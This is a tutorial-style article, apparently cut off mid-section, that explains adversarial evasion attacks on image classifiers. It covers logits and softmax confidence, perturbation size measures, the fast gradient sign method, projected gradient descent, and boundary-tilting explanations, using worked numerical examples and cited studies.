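# Explaining an adversarial attack on a single image: how the classifier's prediction and confidence change

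## What does an attack change about one image, and how is the change measured?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model answer wrongly. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "panda" or "school bus". The attacker alters the pixels, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives the picture a different label. The original picture is the clean image, and the altered picture that the model gets wrong is the adversarial image, which much of the literature calls an adversarial example.

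Attacks like this predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the earliest known cases to 1988 and lists work on spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial inputs for neural networks. Since then, researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

A photograph with altered pixels is no longer a photograph of anything, so calling the model's answer "wrong" requires a convention. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, count an adversarial image as misclassified if the model's label differs from the one that people gave the clean image. They assume that a small change does not alter the true class. Many attacks make invisible changes, but, as they also point out, the definition does not require this.

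### From pixels to confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image *h* pixels high and *w* pixels wide has *hw* brightness values, and a colour image has 3*hw*, three for each pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each value to run from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on), so a 28-by-28 grey image of a handwritten digit becomes 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier takes this list and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest logit.

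Logits can be any size and can be negative, so classifiers usually convert them to probabilities with the softmax function. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class. The formula that produces these probabilities doesn't guarantee that predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten.

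Take a made-up classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat. An attack moves the logits from (5, 3, 1) to (5.5, 9, 1):

| Class | Logit, clean | Probability, clean | Logit, adversarial | Probability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (true class) | 5 | 86.7% | 5.5 | 2.9% |
| Fox | 3 | 11.7% | 9 | 97.0% |
| Bus | 1 | 1.6% | 1 | under 0.1% |

The cat's logit rose from 5 to 5.5, but its probability fell from about 87% to 3%. On the clean image, the cat contributes $e^5 \approx 148$ to the softmax total of 171. On the adversarial image, it contributes $e^{5.5} \approx 245$, but the fox contributes about 8,103 and the total is 8,350. The bus also lost nearly all its probability, even though its logit didn't change. Both classes lost probability because the fox's logit rose so much. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the attack had erased the cat.

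Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Dividing one probability by another cancels the denominators, which leaves $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. On the clean image, the cat logit is 2 higher than the fox logit, so the probability of cat (86.7%) is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that of fox (11.7%). Adding 100 to all three logits would not change any probability.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the label. Doubling the clean image's logits to (10, 6, 2) raises confidence in "cat" to 98.2%, and halving the original logits lowers it to 66.5%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that this scaling leaves all of a classifier's decisions unchanged, and therefore the set of adversarial images too. A model can therefore report higher confidence without being any harder to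 fool. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) used scaling in an attack. It searched for a multiplier that restored a usable signal from a model whose training had weakened it, and the altered images then fooled the model with its original logits.

The margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, tracks an attack more directly than confidence does. The prediction is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. In the example, the margin goes from 5 − 3 = 2 to 5.5 − 9 = −3.5. It falls by 5.5 because the fox logit rises by 6, while the cat logit rises by 0.5, which works against the attack. The margin also keeps changing after confidence levels off. With two classes, confidences of 99.9% and 99.99% look nearly the same on a chart, but their margins are 6.9 and 9.2.

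Doubling a model's logits doubles its logit margin, so you can't tell much about which of two models is more robust from a margin of 4 in one and 2 in the other. The logit margin also doesn't measure how far the pixels must move before the label changes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls that distance the "input margin" and proves that the logit margin can reliably identify images with a small input margin only in models with a property called margin consistency.

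### The size of the perturbation

The perturbation is the adversarial image minus the clean image, pixel by pixel. Suppose a picture has four pixels, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and the attack turns it into (0.23, 0.46, 0.70, 0.90). The perturbation is (+0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). Three measures of its size are in wide use:

- The largest change to any one value, here 0.04. Papers write it as the $L_\infty$ distance.
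- The Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. This is the $L_2$ distance.
- The number of pixels that changed at all, here 2, or the $L_0$ distance.

The letter ε stands for the limit on the attacker's changes to the image. Unless stated otherwise, it is the most that any one pixel value may change.

These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 0.007 gives a largest change of 0.007 and a Euclidean length of about 2.7. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives 1.0 on both measures. The first attack is therefore larger by Euclidean length but more than 140 times smaller by largest change. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best, and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

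*Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for running attacks, also offers a mean squared distance, which averages the squared changes over all the numbers in the image and takes no square root. For the four-pixel picture, this distance is 0.000625, while the Euclidean length is 0.05, so a reported size needs to come with its formula.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how each logit changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST further divides black-box attacks by the output the attacker receives, which is the confidences or logits in score-based attacks and only the final label in decision-based attacks. Recent black-box methods often need fewer than a thousand queries. The attacker can avoid most of these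 queries by attacking a substitute model and hoping that the same image fools the real one. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

The person explaining an attack may have more access to the model than the attacker did. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted labels, which aren't enough to plot the margin. The model's owner can replay the attack and record every logit at every step.

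Attacks can also be targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class, or untargeted, where any wrong class will do. The attacker's choice explains why a targeted attack produces "fox" rather than another wrong class, but for an untargeted attack the explanation has to come from the model and the image. Carlini and Wagner observe that one can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the clean image.

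Whatever its goal, an attack is usually an optimisation problem. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the reverse of training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a fixed set of pictures. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss, while keeping the perturbation within ε. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class, so raising the loss is the same as lowering that probability. For the cat, the loss rises from 0.14 to 3.53.

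### The panda, and what .007 means

The most reproduced example in the field comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it labelled the image "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed each input value by .007, up or down, using the fast gradient sign method, a one-step white-box attack. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The method as they describe it only increases the loss on the correct label, so the attack was untargeted, meaning that they did not choose "gibbon" in advance.

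The figure shows only one label and one percentage for each image. On the clean image, the other 999 classes have a combined probability of 42.3%. The panda's margin was about 0.3 if one class had all of it, and about 7.2 if the 999 classes shared it equally. On the adversarial image, the panda's probability is at most 0.7%, so its margin is about −5 or lower. The margin therefore fell by at least about 5.3, but the two percentages don't show how much further it fell, or whether the panda's own logit fell at all.

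According to the caption, the .007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image file, which stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, after GoogLeNet converts those values to real numbers. The caption does not give the range of the converted values. Elsayed and colleagues put the perturbation at less than 1/255 of the pixel range. If that is right, the range must be wider than 0.007 × 255, or about 1.8, so the inputs cannot have run from 0 to 1. A scale from −1 to 1 would fit, since one 8-bit step on it is about 0.0078. In that case, anyone who copies ".007" into a program whose pixels run from 0 to 1 would apply nearly two 8-bit steps, twice the original change.

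In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow explains that he and his co-authors changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit image used for publication. The two pandas in the famous published figure are therefore the same image, and GoogLeNet would presumably label the right-hand one "panda". Some tiny changes can be stored in an ordinary image file. Carlini and Wagner fooled another ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

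The panda paper alone uses ε in three different senses. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixels from 0 to 1, ε is .25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this large value is reasonable because each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ε is .1, about a fifth of the preprocessed data's standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Elsayed and colleagues show an attack with ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

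Pixel scales are easy to mix up because many programs shift and rescale the pixel values just before passing them to the network. The teaching notes *Introduction to adversarial robustness* tell students to add the perturbation to the original image, before this preprocessing. *Foolbox* divides by the allowed pixel range before it computes any distance.

### One image against a whole dataset

Most research on attacks instead reports a model's accuracy on a test set, first on clean images and then under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on adversarial ones with ε = .25. These error rates are strong evidence about the model, but they don't show which pixels changed the prediction for a given 3 to a 7, or how wide the margin on that 3 was before the attack.

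Error rate and average confidence over a dataset can also rank two models differently. On all ten digits, again at ε = .25, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the adversarial images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network got fewer wrong, 89.4%, but with a higher average confidence of 97.6%. These averages can't be used to predict what either model will do with a particular image of a seven. The maxout network, for example, still classified about one in ten adversarial images correctly.

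An explanation of a single attack, called an instance-level explanation, covers three things that these averages don't: what changed in the image, what changed in the output, and how the two are connected. The perturbation describes the change in the image and should be reported with its size, the measure used and the pixel scale. The logits before and after the attack fully describe the change in the output, while the top label and its confidence describe it only partly. Connecting the two changes requires a claim about the model, for example that a certain patch of pixels raises the fox logit, because subtracting the before values from the after values shows only the changes themselves. Such a claim can be tested by restoring those pixels to their clean values, leaving the rest of the perturbation in place, and checking whether the margin recovers.

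## Why can a change too small to see move the output so far?

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2015) gives an example of a linear classifier with ten inputs, small enough to attack by hand. The classifier multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the products to get a score *s* for class 1. The formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns this score into the probability of class 1. The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is above zero and class 0 otherwise.

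| Input | Weight | Product | Input after attack | Product after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | **−3** | | **2** |

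The clean score of −3 gives class 1 a probability of 4.7%, so the model predicts class 0 with about 95% confidence. To raise the score, the attacker adds 0.5 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.5 from every input with a negative weight. Each of the ten products then rises by 0.5, whatever the input was. This raises the score by 5, from −3 to 2, and the probability of class 1 to 88.1%.

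The clean products mostly cancel, so they total only −3 even though their absolute values add up to 23. The attacker's ten contributions all have the same sign, so none of them cancel. A change of 0.5 is still not tiny compared with the inputs, whose average size is 2.3. A change too small to see would need more inputs to move the output as far.

### From ten inputs to 150,528

For a linear classifier with *n* inputs, changing input *i* by $\eta_i$ changes the score by $w_1\eta_1 + \dots + w_n\eta_n$. If no input may change by more than ε, no term in this sum can exceed $\varepsilon|w_i|$. Setting $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ reaches that limit in every term at once, so the largest possible rise in the score is

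$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues write the largest possible change in a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs as ε*mn*, where ε is the limit on the change to each input, *m* is the average absolute weight and *n* is the number of inputs. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though ε stays the same. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with an average absolute weight of 0.01, changing each value by 0.0033 would be enough to raise the score by 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than one 8-bit step.

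Random changes of the same size move the score far less. Suppose the attacker flips a coin for the sign of each change. The average effect on the score is then zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$. If all the weights have the same absolute value *m*, the typical size is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so the chosen signs move the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random ones. That is about 3 times as far for ten inputs and about 388 times for 150,528. The ratio is largest when the weights are equal in absolute value. For 150,528 weights that follow a bell curve around zero, it would be about 310.

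Raising or lowering each of the ten-number classifier's inputs by 0.5 gives 1,024 possible patterns of change. Only 11 of them lift the score above zero: the one that matches the signs of all ten weights, and the ten that miss just one.

### The same step on a neural network

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that many networks are close enough to linear for this arithmetic to work on them. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Near a given image, one can then approximate the loss *J* by a linear function of the pixel changes:

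$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + g_1\eta_1 + \dots + g_n\eta_n.$$

Here $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value *i*, which tells how fast the loss rises as that value increases. These derivatives, together called the gradient, play the part that the weights played before. The same argument gives the most damaging change within ε, at least for the approximation: $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. This is the fast gradient sign method, which turned the panda into a "gibbon". The computation runs in this order:

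1. Run the clean image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Work backwards through the network (backpropagation), with its parameters fixed, to get the derivative of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each derivative.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the clean image.
5. Clip any value that has left the allowed pixel range.
6. Run the altered image through the network and compare the logits with those from step 1.

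On the ten-number classifier, with class 0 as the true label, each derivative is 0.0474 times the corresponding weight, so it has the same sign as the weight and the method makes exactly the change in the table. Goodfellow and colleagues call the method exact for classifiers of this kind, because no other change within ε raises the loss more. The approximation still badly underestimates the rise in the loss, predicting about 0.24 when the true rise is 2.08, because the loss curves upwards even though the score is linear.

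Keeping only the signs of the derivatives makes sense when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, since a value with a small derivative may then move as far as one with a large derivative. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the best step follows the gradient and moves the most influential values furthest. For the ten-number classifier, both steps have the same direction because all its weights have size 1.

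Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation. On CIFAR-10, with ε = .1, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15% on the attacked images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong labels. This is good evidence that the linear approximation finds a harmful direction, but it doesn't explain why one exists so close to almost every image.

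### Fewer pixels and random noise

If the arithmetic holds for real networks, an attacker who can change only some of the pixels should need to change each one more. In the ten-number classifier, changing five inputs by 1 adds as much to the score as changing all ten by 0.5. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For each of 10,000 images, they attacked only a random subset of the 150,528 values. They used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range.

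The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the fraction of values that the attacker could change. An attack on a tenth of the values therefore succeeds about as often as an attack on all of them with a tenth of the ε. A linear model gives the same rule, since a random tenth of the weights accounts for, on average, a tenth of their total size. If the limit is on Euclidean length, ε is multiplied by the square root of the fraction instead, as in a linear model. Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. These results are averages over random subsets, and Godfrey and colleagues note that well-chosen sets of changes can do better, so the rule can't show how many pixels an attacker must change in a particular image.

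Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise. They measured the Euclidean length of a successful attack on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations of the same image, up to ten times as long as the attack. The attack fooled ResNet50 on 94.2% of the ImageNet images. Of those images, only 2.5% changed label under at least one of the random perturbations. For VGG19, another ImageNet classifier, the figures were 97.07% and 1.4%.

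A lecture by Sutton, Tyukin and colleagues (2024), *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, includes a picture of a plane that the classifier misclassified under 4 of 2,000 random perturbations, with pixel changes of up to 0.3. It misclassified a picture of a cat under 83 of 2,000, with pixel changes of up to 1.6.

Geometry explains much of this gap. Suppose that a flat boundary between two classes lies at Euclidean distance *d* from an image, and that the noise is a random point in a ball of radius *r* around it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

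$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

When *r* is twice *d*, this is about 12% for ten input values and less than $10^{-190}$ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all directions are nearly parallel to the boundary.

Real boundaries don't always fit the flat-boundary formula. In small networks that told two CIFAR-10 classes apart, about 41% of the vulnerable test images changed label at least once in 2,000 tries with noise up to ten times as long as the attack. For a flat boundary at the attack's distance, the formula gives a chance of at most about one in ten million per try. So either the boundaries curve, or they come closer to the images than the attack found. The formula also assumes that the noise keeps the same Euclidean length as pixels are added. If its size per pixel stays fixed instead, the noise gets longer,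 and the chance of a label change need not fall as quickly.

Training on noise offers little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise. Training on adversarial images cut the error rate to 17.9%.

Random noise can serve as a control when explaining a single attack. Randomly flipping the signs of a perturbation's values preserves its largest change, its Euclidean length and the number of pixels it changes. If the original perturbation changes the label and hundreds of these randomized versions don't, its size alone can't explain the new label.

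### The boundary-tilting objection

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that linearity and a large number of inputs are not enough to explain the effect. With more inputs, the attacker's small changes add up to a larger shift in the score, but the unaltered image's score can be larger too.

If each input in the ten-number classifier appears ten times, along with its weight, there are 100 inputs. The clean score becomes −30, and an attack that changes each input by 0.5 adds 50, raising the score to 20. The score still crosses zero at ε = 0.3, as it did with ten inputs, so the extra inputs do not make the label any easier to change.

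Tanay and Griffin ran a similar test on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

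They also constructed two classes of 100-by-100 images with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. No small change fools the model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

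One explanation is that a boundary can separate the training images correctly and still pass so close to them that a tiny change moves an image across it. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. In directions where they hardly vary, the boundary can tilt without changing the classifier's predictions on them.

Suppose we add an eleventh input that is 0 in every clean example and give it a weight of 40. All the clean scores stay the same, including the −3, so no test on clean data would reveal the change. But the absolute weights now add up to 50 instead of 10. Adding 5 to the score therefore takes a change of 0.1 per input instead of 0.5, which makes the model five times easier to fool.

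Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as an angle from the "nearest centroid" classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. In their experiments the angle depended on regularisation, a training setting that discourages a model from using large weights to fit every example. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers. The one trained with regularisation had a tilt of about 3 degrees, and fooling it still took a visible change. The one trained without it fitted even the noise images and had a tilt of about 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it.

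Karpathy saw something similar with linear classifiers on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A strongly regularised model was harder to fool, and its adversarial images looked noticeably different from the originals, but it was only 1.6% accurate. A weakly regularised model was 2.8% accurate, but nearly invisible changes to an image made it 100% confident in a wrong class.

The objection shows that linear behaviour and many inputs are not sufficient for adversarial examples. The arithmetic of the attack still holds, and boundary tilting depends on it, because the eleventh input is dangerous when its large weight adds to the total change an attacker can make to the score. Whether an invisible change is enough depends on how large the sum of the absolute weights is compared with the clean score. Adding inputs doesn't always affect this comparison the way copying them did. If the products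 in the clean score mostly cancel, the score can grow much more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights, and the extra inputs then help the attacker.

Tanay and Griffin make a weaker claim about deep networks. They hypothesize, based on how similar the perturbations look, that these networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting caused by overfitting. But when they rescaled each pixel of the digits before training, the best linear model had a test error of only 1.2% and was still tilted by about 86 degrees. A heavily tilted model can evidently do well on new images, so "overfitting" in its usual sense doesn't describe it.

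### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no new detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank detailed images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used collections of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures, and trained 16 models at each size for each collection, some with defences against attacks.

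Larger images were easier to attack. For the most robust model at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for AI-generated ones. The typical change per value therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.5, while the number of pixels grew 39-fold. In Tanay and Griffin's digit test, the typical change per value had stayed almost the same. Fine detail might explain the difference, since it gives a model more patterns to use, but the 2026 models were also deep networks rather than linear ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the images or the networks' design.

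The same team checked an assumption behind several theorems that derive adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry alone. Those theorems assume that each class of images spreads fairly smoothly through the space of possible images. In the three collections, however, each class occupied a part of the space that shrank rapidly as resolution rose. The team worked through one of the theorems with its measurements and found that it did not guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

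Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a different geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from images of random noise and altered each one until a network was over 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. For a standard ResNet-50, the resulting images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while natural images of a class varied in only about 20. They argue that a region that fills so much of the space must pass close to almost any picture. Because natural images vary in so few directions, the boundaries between classes would also have many other directions in which to tilt.

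Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust. This correlation is limited evidence that the number of dimensions affects robustness, because the measured number may partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. If a slight change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the altered images will still vary in nearly every direction, as the original noise did.

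In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions for. The features therefore overlap, and a change to one can disturb others. In toy models, changing superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a full image classifier, they report only the effect of robustness training on superposition. They also state that researchers have not agreed on the fundamental mechanism.

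## How does confidence change as the perturbation grows, and where does the label change?

Changing every input of the ten-number classifier by 0.5 took it from 95% confidence in class 0 to 88% confidence in class 1. Smaller changes with the same ten signs fill in the path between those two points:

| ε | Score | Probability of class 1 | Confidence in the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | 95.3% (class 0) |
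| 0.1 | −2 | 11.9% | 88.1% (class 0) |
| 0.2 | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% (class 0) |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 50% (tie) |
| 0.4 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% (class 1) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% (class 1) |

Each 0.1 increase in ε adds exactly 1 to the score, so the score rises in a straight line. The probability of class 1 follows an S-curve, rising by 7 percentage points over the first 0.1, 23 over the third and 15 over the fifth. It rises fastest in the middle because of the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

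As ε grows, confidence in the predicted class falls and then rises. It is 88.1% at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, but the prediction is correct at 0.1 and wrong at 0.5. A chart of the top class's confidence is therefore hard to read without the labels.

The threshold is the smallest perturbation size, for one image and one way of perturbing it, at which the label changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is the distance of the score from zero divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 3/10 = 0.3. (The ten-number classifier counts a tie as class 0, so strictly the label changes just above 0.3.)

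The label changes where the two leading classes tie, so neither can have more than 50% confidence at that point. If the cat picture's logits move in a straight line from their clean values to their adversarial ones, cat and fox tie 36% of the way along, at 49.6% each. In a model with a thousand classes, the two leading classes can tie with only a few per cent confidence each.

### Straight scores and curved confidence in real networks

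Goodfellow and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for a maxout network and one handwritten 4. They computed the fast gradient sign direction once, added it to the image in growing amounts, and also subtracted it, recording all ten logits at each value of ε. They describe the resulting lines as conspicuously piecewise linear, meaning they are made of straight segments joined at corners. The correct class had the highest logit only in a narrow range of ε around the clean image. Outside that range, the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε, and the logits became extreme once the image no longer resembled a digit.

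They took the wide ranges as evidence against an older view that adversarial images lie in tiny scattered pockets. If that view were right, a slightly larger or smaller step would often restore the correct label. The plot shows only one digit and one direction, so it illustrates this argument more than it proves it.

Carlini and Wagner ran a broader check on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each clean image to an adversarial one and recorded the logit of the attacker's target class. It rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, and they concluded that the class's probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve. However, the logit's path can still bend visibly at a correlation of 0.9. They also measured only one logit, while the label depends on the margin between two.

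Because the S-curve starts flat, an attack that follows the softmax probabilities has almost no gradient to use at first, even when the label is easy to change. For an objective computed from these probabilities, Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and about $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial image, roughly half a million times larger. The confidence likewise barely changes over the first part of the path, even though the gap between the logits is already shrinking.

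A defence called defensive distillation made the curve even flatter. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, then removes the division, which leaves the logits about 100 times larger. The softmax then gives nearly every image a confidence so close to 100% that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Its inventors had reported that the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits, fooled the distilled networks on every image. In successful targeted attacks on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16 without the defence and 0.18 with it.

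Multiplying the ten-number classifier's weights by 100 has the same effect. The probability of class 1 rises from 0.0045% at ε = 0.29 to 99.995% at ε = 0.31, so the S-curve becomes almost a vertical step. The label still changes at ε = 0.3.

### Three curves that look alike

Plots of confidence during an attack can come from three different procedures:

- Compute one perturbation and scale it up, as in the plot of the handwritten 4.
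- Run the whole attack afresh at each value of ε. Neighbouring points on this curve can come from quite different perturbations, and even from different wrong classes.
- Run an iterative attack once, with ε fixed, and record the confidence after each step. The horizontal axis then counts steps and does not measure the size of the change.

With the fast gradient sign method, scaling and rerunning give the same curve, because the method always uses the gradient at the clean image. The curves separate with projected gradient descent, which computes a new gradient at every step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule as

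$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y))\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is the true label, *J* is the loss and α is the step size. The projection Π resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its clean value to that limit. On the ten-number classifier, with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the probability of class 1 rises from 4.7% to 26.9%, 73.1% and 88.1% over three steps. The third step would bring the total change in each input to 0.6, so the projection cuts it back to 0.5, and further steps have no effect.

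Many versions of the attack start from a random point within ε of the clean image, so their step curves don't begin at the clean image's confidence. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that the researchers who introduced the attack ran it from many random points and reached similar loss each time. They argued from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their argument rests on experiments, and all the runs could have missed a higher loss.

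On a linear model, all three curves only rise or level off. To see how they can fall back, suppose we change the ten-number classifier so that whenever its score exceeds 1, it subtracts twice the excess. A score of 1.5 becomes 0.5, and a score of 3 becomes −1. A network can do this with one extra hidden unit.

| ε | Class 1, same direction scaled up | Class 1, best attack within ε |
|---|---|---|
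| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.6 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Scaling the original direction past 0.4 weakens the attack, and at 0.6 the classifier predicts the correct label again. This is how the model actually behaves along that line, not a plotting error. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports this kind of failure with the fast gradient sign method, which on some datasets could not get every image misclassified, however large ε was. Clipping can also bend the curve, because pixels that reach black or white stop changing while the others continue to change.

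The highest loss on the true class that an attack can reach within ε can't fall as ε grows, because every change allowed at 0.4 is also allowed at 0.6. If an attack rerun at a larger ε reaches a lower loss, the search failed to find the best attack, and the attacker can reuse the earlier image. Confidence in the predicted class can still dip, as it does around the threshold.

The step curve can fall even when the model and ε stay the same. With ε = 0.6 and steps of 0.15, projected gradient descent raises the bent classifier's probability of class 1 from 4.7% to 18.2%, 50% and then 62.2%. The third step goes past the peak, so the gradient now points back, and the fourth step returns to 50%. The run then alternates between 50% and 62.2% and never reaches the 73.1% peak between them. If it stopped after four steps, at 50%, the attack would look like a failure. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial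 Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes projected gradient descent as returning the perturbation with the highest loss from any step, which avoids part of this problem. The adversarial image in a figure may therefore come from the middle of the curve.

The attack method also affects the threshold. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which each method made their MNIST network predict the easiest wrong class. The average was 0.22 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.14 for an iterative version that recomputes the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.015 and 0.0078. A threshold found by scaling a perturbation in a single direction can be nearly twice the one found by a better attack.

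A common shortcut is to find the threshold by starting with a large ε and repeatedly halving it. This works only if the label changes once and stays changed as ε grows. On the bent classifier, testing the scaled direction at ε = 0.6 gives class 0, which could be mistaken for proof that no smaller step changes the label. Checking many values of ε from zero upwards would show that the label changes at 0.3.

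### Attacks that search for the boundary

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and does the most damage it can. A minimum-size attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. DeepFool, one of the best-known minimum-size attacks, treats the network as linear near the current image, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats:

1. For each class other than the original one, compute how far its logit trails the original class's logit.
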